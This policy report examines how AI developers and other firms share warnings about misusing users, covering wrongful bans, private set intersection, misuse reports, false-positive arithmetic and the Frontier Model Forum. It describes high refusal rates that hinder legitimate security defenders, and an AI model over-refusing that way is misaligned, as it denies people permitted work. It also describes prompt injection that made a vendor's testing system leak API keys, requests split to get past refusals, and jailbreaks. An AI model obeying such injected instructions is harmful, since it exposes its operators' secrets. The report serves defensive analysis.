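In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals. A nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment with a doctor, and his wife used his phone to send them. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Kashmir Hill told the family's story in the *New York Times* in August 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

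Mark's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days after he took them, Google disabled the account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost his email, his contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider, and without it he could not receive the codes he needed to log in to other services.

Mark explained the medical reason in an appeal, but Google rejected the appeal. Google had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his data. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to reach Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark then sent Google the police report but still did not get his account back.

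Google stood by its decision. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures and had later found an older video in the account that they also considered a problem. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like an innocent family moment.

Google made this mistake without a signal from any other company. Its software flagged the pictures, and a person then reviewed them. Lantern also requires a manual review before a company shares a signal, but a reviewer can look carefully at an image and still not know that a doctor asked for it. If Google had shared Mark's email address, other companies could have investigated their own services, found nothing, and left his accounts alone. If it had shared hashes of the pictures, and they were also in another online backup, a second reviewer would have seen the same images without knowing about the doctor's request.

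The police cleared Mark, but Google still did not have to restore his account. If Google had put him on a shared list, he would also have needed every company that received it to correct its records. An AI developer that warned others about a banned user would need a way to tell them all if it reversed the ban.

### Comparing account lists without revealing them

Before companies can warn each other about an account, they have to find out whether they share a user. The simplest way is for one to send the other the email addresses of its suspects. But the recipient then learns about everyone on the list, including people who have never used its service.

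Hashing email addresses before sharing them adds little protection. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but the recipient can take a list of addresses from an old data breach, hash each one and look for matches. An ordinary graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes per second, so even a very long list takes little time. The companies could add a secret word to every address before hashing it. This would stop an outsider who stole the hashed list, but not the recipient, who also knows the secret word.

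Private set intersection is a family of methods for finding the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, each company has a secret number, called its key. Suppose company A has flagged the addresses of Ana, Ben and Cho, and company B has flagged those of Ben, Dev and Eli.

1. Both companies use the same public method to turn each address into a number. Ben's becomes 2 on both lists.
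2. Company A raises each of its numbers to the power of its key, divides by an agreed prime number and keeps the remainder. With a key of 3 and the prime 23, Ben's number becomes 8, because 2³ = 8. Company A sends the three results to B.
3. Company B does the same to the numbers it has received, using its own key, 5. It turns 8 into 16, because 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16. It returns the results in the same order, so A knows which address each belongs to.
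4. Company B also applies its key to its own three numbers, shuffles them and sends them to A. Ben's is now 9, because 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9.
5. Company A applies its key to B's numbers. It turns 9 into 16, because 9³ = 729, which also leaves a remainder of 16. It then looks for results that appear on both lists.

| List | Address | Starting number | After the owner's key | After both keys |
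| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Ana | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A | Ben | 2 | 8 | **16** |
| A | Cho | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| B | Ben | 2 | 9 | **16** |
| B | Dev | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | Eli | 18 | 3 | 4 |

Ben's two results are equal because the order of the keys doesn't matter. If *h* is the starting number and *a* and *b* are the keys, then (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ. Company A learns that Ben is on both lists and that B's list has three entries, but it does not learn about Dev or Eli. Company B learns only how many addresses A has, unless A chooses to tell it about the match.

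With numbers this small, either company could try every possible key. Real systems use numbers so large that no publicly known method can recover a key in a practical amount of time. This also prevents B from testing a guess that Ana is on A's list, because B can compute her starting number but cannot apply A's key to see whether the result matches.

A company can still cheat by putting guesses on its own list. If A entered a million addresses from a data breach, it would learn which ones B had flagged. The companies could limit the lists' length, or ask an auditor to check that every address belongs to a user with a documented violation. They would also need to format addresses identically, because changing one character produces a different number. An offender who registers with a new address for each service will not match.

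Private set intersection protects people who are on only one list, but it does not make a match correct. The calculation would still give 16 if Company A had flagged Ben because it misunderstood a photograph or a prompt, and B had flagged him because of an earlier warning from A. It would also give 16 if somebody else had signed up with Ben's address.

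## What AI developers detect and how noisy it is

An AI developer can see what a user asks its model to write, but usually can't tell whether anyone sent the phishing email or ran the malware. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they find, and the cases in those reports give some idea of which evidence another company could use.

### Three cases

In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and asked for help with emails and programming. It has not disclosed how it first noticed them. Many of the emails were short, polite messages claiming to come from academics or conference organisers, and read on their own, they could have been genuine.

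The better evidence came from public reports by two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, about hackers who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the accounts' activity overlapped with what those reports described. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, and some of the code the users developed resembled the hackers' malware. OpenAI closed the accounts and shared "relevant indicators" with unnamed industry partners.

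Another AI developer could easily use the email address by searching its own accounts for a match. To use the resemblance between the programs, it would need the code and someone able to compare that code with the malware.

The second case is an investment scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators happened to text an OpenAI investigator. Their messages invited people to join WhatsApp groups named after what looked like a real investment firm. In the groups, about half a dozen accounts chatted about investing, one posing as the expert and the others as more or less confident customers. The scammers had written the whole conversation and used ChatGPT to translate it from Chinese in a single block. WhatsApp banned the groups, and the scammers then told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

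OpenAI could see the scammers preparing the script, and WhatsApp could see the groups where they used it, so each company had evidence the other lacked. OpenAI reports that it and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have each shared information about scammers that contributed to further investigations and bans.

In the third case, the attackers used other people's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that had stolen data from hotel-booking and financial companies before it turned to the AI industry. The group planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which made the system reveal the vendor's API keys (secret codes that give software access to a model) for several AI providers. The group used these keys to continue its attacks, and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.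 It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

Anthropic published the IP addresses the attackers used. It also shared intelligence from the cases in its report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The other providers had an obvious use for a warning in this case, because they could cancel the stolen keys.

Stolen keys make account-level signals misleading. Another attacker, a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, used only stolen keys for a month. He rotated them so that his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. If Anthropic had shared the email addresses linked to those keys as suspicious, it would have reported the victims.

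### What one developer learned from another

People who misuse one model often use others too. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation, a covert campaign to sway public opinion. That October, OpenAI reported that it had linked the campaign to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI credited the connection to Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting".

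This is direct evidence that a developer can learn something new from another's findings, but both companies had already acted by the time OpenAI made the connection, and OpenAI did not explain which details matched. Anthropic had also published its findings, so the case does not show what a private channel would add. If OpenAI had privately shared the actor's email addresses in 2024, Anthropic might have found the operation sooner, but only if the actor had reused them.

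Another case from the same report better supports fast sharing. In 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian operation called Stop News, but the operators came back. They wrote scripts for news videos aimed at African audiences, split some into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for an AI video generator. OpenAI could not confirm which company's generator they used. That company may have seen only descriptions of short, unconnected scenes, while OpenAI had the full script, which praised Russia's role in Africa. A warning would have given the video company context it could not get from its own data.

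Sharing between a few large developers would not reach every model. The Chinese-language phishing group also looked into automating its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In a later case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT, which refused, to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the wider effort seemed to run AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines.

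### How long indicators last and who can check them

The next table compares the main types of misuse indicator. The ratings are rough judgements based on the published cases.

| Indicator | How long it stays useful | How ambiguous it is | Can another company check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's domain | Days to months, since a new one is cheap | Low if the attacker registered it, higher if he hacked it | Yes, from public records and the site itself |
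| Network address | Often hours or days | High, because many people share VPNs and proxies | Partly: it can find matching logins but not tell who was behind them |
| Payment data | Until the card expires or the owner cancels it | Medium, because the card may be stolen | Partly: it can find a match, but the bank knows more about theft |
| Email address | From one session to several years | Low if the attacker created it, high if he took it over | Partly: it can find a match and sometimes public evidence of phishing |
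| Prompt pattern | Often months, unless the user learns what gives him away | High, because legitimate users make similar requests | Only if its own users show the same pattern |
| Inferred intent | As long as the person keeps the same goal | Very high | No, unless the sender shares the conversations |

Domains are the easiest indicators to check, but an AI developer can learn little from them about who its users are. If it searched for conversations that mention a phishing site, it would also find researchers investigating the site and people who wanted to know if it was safe.

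Network addresses are weak evidence because serious offenders hide them. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the operators of two influence campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) connected through VPNs.

Email addresses can be just as short-lived. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* reports that in 2025, Russian-speaking malware developers signed up with temporary addresses and used each account for a single conversation, making one small improvement to their program before abandoning it. By the time another AI developer received such an address, nobody would be using it. Payment data should be harder to replace, but one of the criminals in Anthropic's report ran an online shop for stolen card records. An AI developer that shared a stolen card number would implicate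 the cardholder.

AI also helps attackers replace their indicators faster. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until it passed, changing its file hash each time.

Prompt patterns reflect more of how someone works, so they should last longer. In one of the June 2026 cases, the users wrote in Simplified Chinese but asked for English social media posts that posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They also uploaded a work report about creating accounts that would escape detection. OpenAI then found matching posts on X. But users can change a habit if they learn that it gives them away. After months of online discussion about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out.

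Intent is the most useful thing to know and the hardest to pass on. Users sometimes reveal it, as when a few people working in a romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". More often, investigators have to infer intent from many small clues. OpenAI concluded that the two influence campaigns in its June report probably originated in China, but it couldn't establish which institution the operators of one campaign worked for. It also found images that suggested a link between that campaign and an older operation, but considered them too little evidence to prove a connection. A short label such as "influence operation" would hide this uncertainty from a recipient.

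An inference about a group can also be wrong about its members. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian operation that had set up a fake think tank in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. OpenAI gave information about the case to the authorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI believes the think tank's local employees did not know they were working for Russians. A shared list of everyone connected with the think tank would have included those employees.

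Known images of child sexual abuse are an exception, because a developer can match them by hash. In the first half of 2026, hash matches accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports Anthropic sent to the US centre that collects them (Anthropic, 2026).

### When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

A program that extracts saved passwords from a browser is useful both to a thief and to a company testing whether its employees' passwords are safe, and both may ask a model for it in the same words. People in the field call this dual use.

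OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone". One group of Korean-speaking users, whose activity resembled that of known North Korean hackers, asked about converting browser extensions, setting up VPN servers and reading browser cookies. Each account stuck to one kind of task, so no single account looked much like an attacker's. In another case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking criminal's direct requests for malware, and he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that he probably assembled himself. OpenAI therefore tries to judge patterns of behaviour instead of single requests.

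OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. Someone who wants to check a suspicious message usually pastes it into the chat, so a detector that looked only for scam text could flag up to three potential victims for every scammer.

Checking who the user is helps only up to a point. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that give vetted security professionals more freedom. But one of the extortionists in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for responsibly reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had broken into. In another case, two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. All three could have presented themselves as defenders with some justification.

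Stricter filters also hinder defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that its automated monitors may affect legitimate security work while the company calibrates them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

The most detailed attempt to separate dangerous users from the rest is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, recording 13,873 observations.

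Two thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another inside a network an attacker has already entered. Lateral movement was the strongest sign of high risk of any technique. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor indicator of risk. An espionage campaign that received the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The number also varied little with skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The espionage campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let the model carry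 out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

The score adds up three components: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Guru and colleagues added the components because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. An inexperienced user who accidentally creates a working computer worm can therefore receive a substantial score without showing any sign of bad intent. The score makes sense for deciding which cases deserve attention, but a company that received it from Anthropic would be wrong to read it as the probability that the user was a criminal.

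The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The bigger limitation for sharing is that the review covered only accounts Anthropic had already banned. It had no comparison group of legitimate security testers, who also practise lateral movement, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a given pattern would lead to a false accusation.

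### Why a good detector flags mostly innocent people

A hypothetical developer has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people using its model to prepare serious attacks, a base rate of 0.001%. The developer's detector flags 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 misusers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, which is about 100,000 users. Its precision is 900 / 100,900, or about 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 flagged users have done nothing wrong, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users.

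The developer then requires corroboration, such as an email address that has sent phishing messages or a post on another site that matches the model's output. Suppose the detector and corroboration together catch 60% of misusers and wrongly flag one harmless account in a million.

| | Detector alone | With corroboration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misusers flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | about 100,000 | about 100 |
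| Precision | 0.9% | 86% |

The developer loses a third of the misusers it had found but removes 99.9% of the false flags. Reviewing the whole list by hand, at ten minutes per flag, would take almost 17,000 hours, or about nine years for one full-time employee. Some misusers would also leave no outside evidence.

Suppose the developer shares its flags with four other companies, which automatically ban anyone on the list. At each company, half of the flagged people have an account. If the list comes from the detector alone, the four companies together close 1,800 accounts belonging to misusers and 200,000 belonging to innocent people. If it contains only corroborated flags, they close 1,200 accounts belonging to misusers and 200 belonging to innocent people. Sharing doesn't change the list's precision, but an innocent person on it can now lose access to five models instead of one.

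The companies could instead ban only people whom at least two of them had flagged. If all five had the same 100 million users, used equally good detectors and made independent mistakes, about 1,000 innocent people would get two or more flags, as would nearly all of the 1,000 misusers. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 50% without any further investigation.

The detectors' mistakes would be correlated, though, because a security tester sends similar requests to whichever model she uses and the companies' detectors look for similar things. In the worst case, all five detectors would flag the same 100,000 innocent people, and a second flag would add no information. Dual use therefore makes agreement between AI developers less informative than it seems, even if none of them copies another's verdict.

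A real developer's precision could be much better or worse than in this example, because the number of misusers is unknown. OpenAI's October 2025 and June 2026 reports and Anthropic's review of 832 accounts don't include false-positive rates.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses. The table below combines the half-yearly counts from its Transparency Hub. Anthropic released the first three sets of counts in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last row is from July 2026.

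| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. Reversals may have grown faster than bans because its detectors became less accurate, or because its reviewers became more lenient or had more time.

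These figures can't be turned into an error rate for misuse detection. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country. It mentions these reasons only in the two later updates, so the rows may not cover quite the same kinds of ban. Only about 3% of the people it banned in early 2026 appealed. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million people in six months. The real number is probably lower, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people running thousands of fake accounts. But reviewers can reject a valid appeal, as Google did with the father who had photographed his son for a doctor.

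If Anthropic had shared every ban, it would have had to send about 230 corrections a day for the confirmed reversals alone, and every recipient would have had to act on them.

Some people find it hard to appeal because they don't know what happened. In April 2026, the Hacker News user alpinisme wrote in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that everyone at his agricultural technology company, about 70 people, had their Claude accounts suspended. Each received an email that read like a personal ban, and nobody had warned the company's administrators. A day later, they were still waiting for a reply to their appeal. His report is unconfirmed, and the suspensions may have been justified, since the reason for them is unknown.

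A restriction can also be less visible than a ban. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell people when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns.

### Security researchers who lost access

In August 2026, several security researchers lost access to Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI offers to people it has vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. They reported this on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One had passed the identity check on August 11 and lost access on August 19. Several wrote that they had received no warning, and that the programme's page invited them to start verification as if they had never applied.

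A notice in the thread, apparently from OpenAI, blamed a technical issue that had affected "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify their identity again. For some, this made things worse. One person reported that after three failed attempts, the system would not let him try again. Another, who had used the programme for more than a month, wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that support staff had confirmed the fault and told him to reapply, but that the new check then found him ineligible. Staff told him they could not restore the old result or change the new one.

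According to OpenAI, no detector had flagged these researchers for misuse, so they were not false positives in the usual sense. The thread shows that a company can acknowledge an error and still fail to undo it for some of the people affected, even on its own service. It doesn't show how many people lost access or how many eventually got it back.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* explains that a user can also lose this status innocently, by switching off a security setting or by having no approved hardware key, a small device for logging in. If OpenAI told other developers only that someone had lost trusted access, those developers could not tell a suspected attacker from a researcher who had removed a key or been affected by a technical fault.

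## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and proposed clearing houses

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a private channel for warning each other about dangers from advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs it under a voluntary agreement that all six signed in March 2025. The Forum is a trade association for US tax purposes, like the Cyber Threat Alliance, but its members seem to exchange different kinds of information. The examples it gives are mainly ways of getting past a model's safeguards rather than lists of suspicious users.

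### What the six companies agreed to

The Forum has had a mandate to set up secure information-sharing since its launch in July 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent the year before the agreement working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It also tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of making a model ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published its threat reports.

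The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier models. Examples are jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
- **Threats**, which the Forum defines as threats of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. Examples are possible attackers, methods of attack and cyber-threat indicators.
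- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways recipients may use the information they receive.

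| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
| --- | --- |
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection, develop indicators and profile attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change safety training, for example by generating data that closes a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
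| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at detecting odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

If Anthropic discovered a prompt that made Claude explain how to produce a nerve agent, it could share the prompt through the channel. Google could then try it on Gemini, add it to its tests and train its next model to refuse it, but would not be allowed to use it in a sales pitch about Claude's weaknesses.

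That limit is hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned how a rival's filter works will still know it when she works on her own company's product. The Forum says it has built legal and technical infrastructure that keeps exchanges secure and confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures that members comply with antitrust law. It does not explain how the infrastructure works or who checks that recipients keep to the nine uses.

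None of the nine items on the list mentions closing an account. A company might argue that banning someone after another member's warning counts as threat detection, but the list reads more naturally as permission to build better detectors. By contrast, Lantern, the child-safety programme, sets out what a recipient must do before it acts against a user.

### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had shared the information the agreement covers. It gives three examples: security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

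Members have probably shared information about attackers too. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the private channel is also for threat intelligence (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Neither he nor the update gives an example of one company sending another an IP address, an email address or the name of a group. The agreement allows members to send such indicators, but it is unclear how often they do.

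Jailbreaks are a sensible place to start because the recipient can test them on its own model and doesn't have to trust the sender. Testing may take several attempts, since models don't always give the same answer. A jailbreak also need not contain any personal data, and a false report wastes the recipient's time but doesn't cause anyone to lose an account. A suspicious email address is personal data that the recipient can't test in this way, and a mistaken report could lead it to close an innocent user's account.

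The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts about cybersecurity and biology, along with datasets for testing them. This work could later help with account-level signals. If all six companies ran their detectors on the same borderline requests, they would learn where their definitions of misuse differ, which they would need to know before relying on each other's labels.

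### Whether "threats" include ordinary misuse

Someone can misuse a model without breaking into anything, for example by paying for an account and asking the model to translate a scam. The next table applies the Forum's definition of threats to several kinds of misuse, mostly taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published cases. The answers are judgements, since the Forum has not publicly ruled on such cases.

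| Case | Is it a "threat"? |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers use stolen API keys to reach a model | Yes, because they have no right to use it |
| A user jailbreaks a model to get malware | Probably, as manipulation, and the jailbreak itself is a vulnerability |
| People in China use a VPN to reach ChatGPT and run an influence campaign | Arguably, but only because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China |
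| Scammers with ordinary accounts ask for a translation | Probably not |
| Someone asks several models harmless-looking questions that add up to a plan for a biological weapon | Doubtful, because no single request breaks or bypasses anything |

A company could read the agreement more broadly, treating anyone who breaks its terms of service as an unauthorised user of its model. But most of the millions of accounts that Anthropic bans might then count as threats, which would fit poorly with an agreement that the Forum calls deliberately narrow.

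The better argument for including misuse is that the Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of a threat and allows members to use shared information to improve systems that detect possible misuse. Whoever wrote these terms evidently had misusers in mind. But the example illustrates a definition about attacks on models, and a rule about how recipients may use information doesn't expand what senders may share. Members can also improve their misuse detectors using only a jailbreak, without any information about the people misusing models.

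The narrow reading therefore fits better. It covers people who break into a model or trick it, but not people who simply ask. This is unfortunate in the biological case, because a careful attacker could divide his questions among several companies so that each saw only a fragment. A shared warning could be the only way to notice him, yet the definition of threats fits him worst. The companies could still warn each other outside the Forum, as OpenAI and Meta have done about scammers.

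### Results without numbers

The Forum calls the first year's results promising. In its May 2026 brief, it reports that shared information led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies and helped the Forum develop practical resources against misuse.

The Forum doesn't publish how many reports members send, how many turn out to be wrong, how long recipients keep them or how a sender corrects a mistake. The Tech Coalition and GIFCT publish some counts for their programmes, though neither gives a proper error rate. The Forum could publish how many jailbreaks members shared, what proportion worked on at least one other company's model and how long the fixes took. With only six members, even totals could reveal something about other companies' reports, since each company can subtract its own. Annual figures would reduce that problem.

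Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how many reports the channel carries each year or whether all six companies contribute. The Forum has not announced a minimum contribution like the Cyber Threat Alliance's, but free-riding should be easier to notice among six companies than among 39.

Retention and correction rules matter more for accusations against people than for jailbreaks, because an old accusation can keep an innocent person off several services for years. Keeping an old jailbreak harms nobody, and it is still useful for testing new models. The Forum may have private rules on retention and correction, but people outside its member companies cannot know whether those rules would protect them.

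### Why the Forum keeps the channel narrow

Much of the Forum's case for confidentiality depends on distinguishing information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and voluntary, and members both give and receive information. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority after something has gone wrong, and the law often requires it. If telling a rival about a near miss triggered a duty to tell a regulator, company lawyers would advise saying nothing. The Forum adds that people share less when they fear lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage.

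Its reason for the narrow scope is more practical. A channel with a vague purpose can send people too many reports without context, and can also miss those who need a warning because nobody is responsible for passing it on. A channel with three categories can connect the teams who work on a particular problem. Meserole similarly advised Congress to value "signal rather than volume".

These are good reasons to keep effective jailbreaks secret, at least until other developers have fixed them, but weaker reasons to withhold statistics or correction rules, which wouldn't help an attacker.

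The narrow scope also seems to leave out fraud and covert propaganda, which make up much of the misuse OpenAI finds. The agreement is mainly for risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks.

### Companies outside the agreement

Neither Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, nor any Chinese developer is among the Forum's six members. In February 2026, the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and was also exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

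The case for a wider group is that attackers can move to whichever model has the weakest defences. If six companies fix a jailbreak, it may still work on a seventh company's model. The Russian-speaking group that stole API keys tried its methods on about thirty AI companies, at least two dozen of which must have been outside the Forum.

But every new recipient could leak a jailbreak, and Paine and colleagues observed that people tend to share less in a large, mixed group. The Forum could address both concerns by sending unfixed jailbreaks only to companies whose models are vulnerable, and releasing them to a larger group later. The Traffic Light Protocol already has labels for limiting who may receive information.

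Members also cooperate in smaller groups. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. It is unclear whether the three companies used the Forum's channel.

### Proposals for a clearing house

Since 2025, several groups have proposed other places to share information about AI threats. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. Existing ISACs let companies in one industry, such as banking or energy, exchange warnings. A year later, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center for classified information. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, used to run the Pentagon agency that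 counters weapons of mass destruction. In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

| Proposal | Operator | Members | Content | Protections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-ISAC | US Department of Homeland Security | Mainly operators of critical infrastructure | Threats to the security of AI systems | Still under discussion in February 2026 |
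| AI Threat Fusion Center | A new body that government and companies would govern together | US agencies and frontier developers | Classified intelligence, suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and outputs | No identifiable user logs, no punitive use, less legal risk for companies |
| SAFE | An independent body that no single vendor controls | Organisations across the AI industry | Security incidents and near misses | Confidential reports, no blame or enforcement |

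### The government centre and its faster rival

The Action Plan also gave the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office a part in setting up the AI-ISAC, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since.

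CISA's influence over AI security may also be shrinking. In October 2026, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project.

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information-technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using current ISACs rather than creating a new centre. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution. Both represent channels that a new body might displace, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress supports their argument.

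The government has moved faster on a narrower task. An executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House announced the resulting group in mid-July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Members, including developers of open models, tell each other about software flaws that AI systems have found, so that they don't duplicate work in finding and fixing them.

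This clearinghouse can help a hospital learn that its software needs a patch, but it isn't designed to tell an AI developer which of its users might attack the hospital. The AI-ISAC would probably have the same gap. Under the Action Plan, it is meant to help infrastructure operators protect their AI systems. A water company might learn that outsiders can hijack its chatbot, but the plan doesn't obviously give Anthropic a way to warn OpenAI about a customer.

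### Hersman's fusion center

Hersman's proposal comes closest to covering dangerous users. It was partly a response to the US government forcing Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable 5 models in June 2026. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons and restored access on June 30 after the two reached an agreement. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts.

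She thinks biological weapons could cause the next such crisis. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders have established ways to share unclassified warnings about them, but attempts to misuse AI for biology are rare, and much of the evidence about people who want biological weapons is secret. A developer might notice a customer asking how to grow a certain bacterium, while an intelligence agency might know that a front company is buying equipment for a weapons programme. Either piece of evidence could look innocent until someone combined the two.

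In Hersman's plan, companies would give the center patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. They would not share identifiable user logs or proprietary information. This protects users but would often prevent the center from establishing that the customer works for the front company. The center could describe a suspicious pattern and let each developer search its own accounts. That would work well only for distinctive patterns, because most people who ask how to grow bacteria, for example, are students or scientists. The two sides could perhaps compare names through private set intersection, although Hersman doesn't suggest it.

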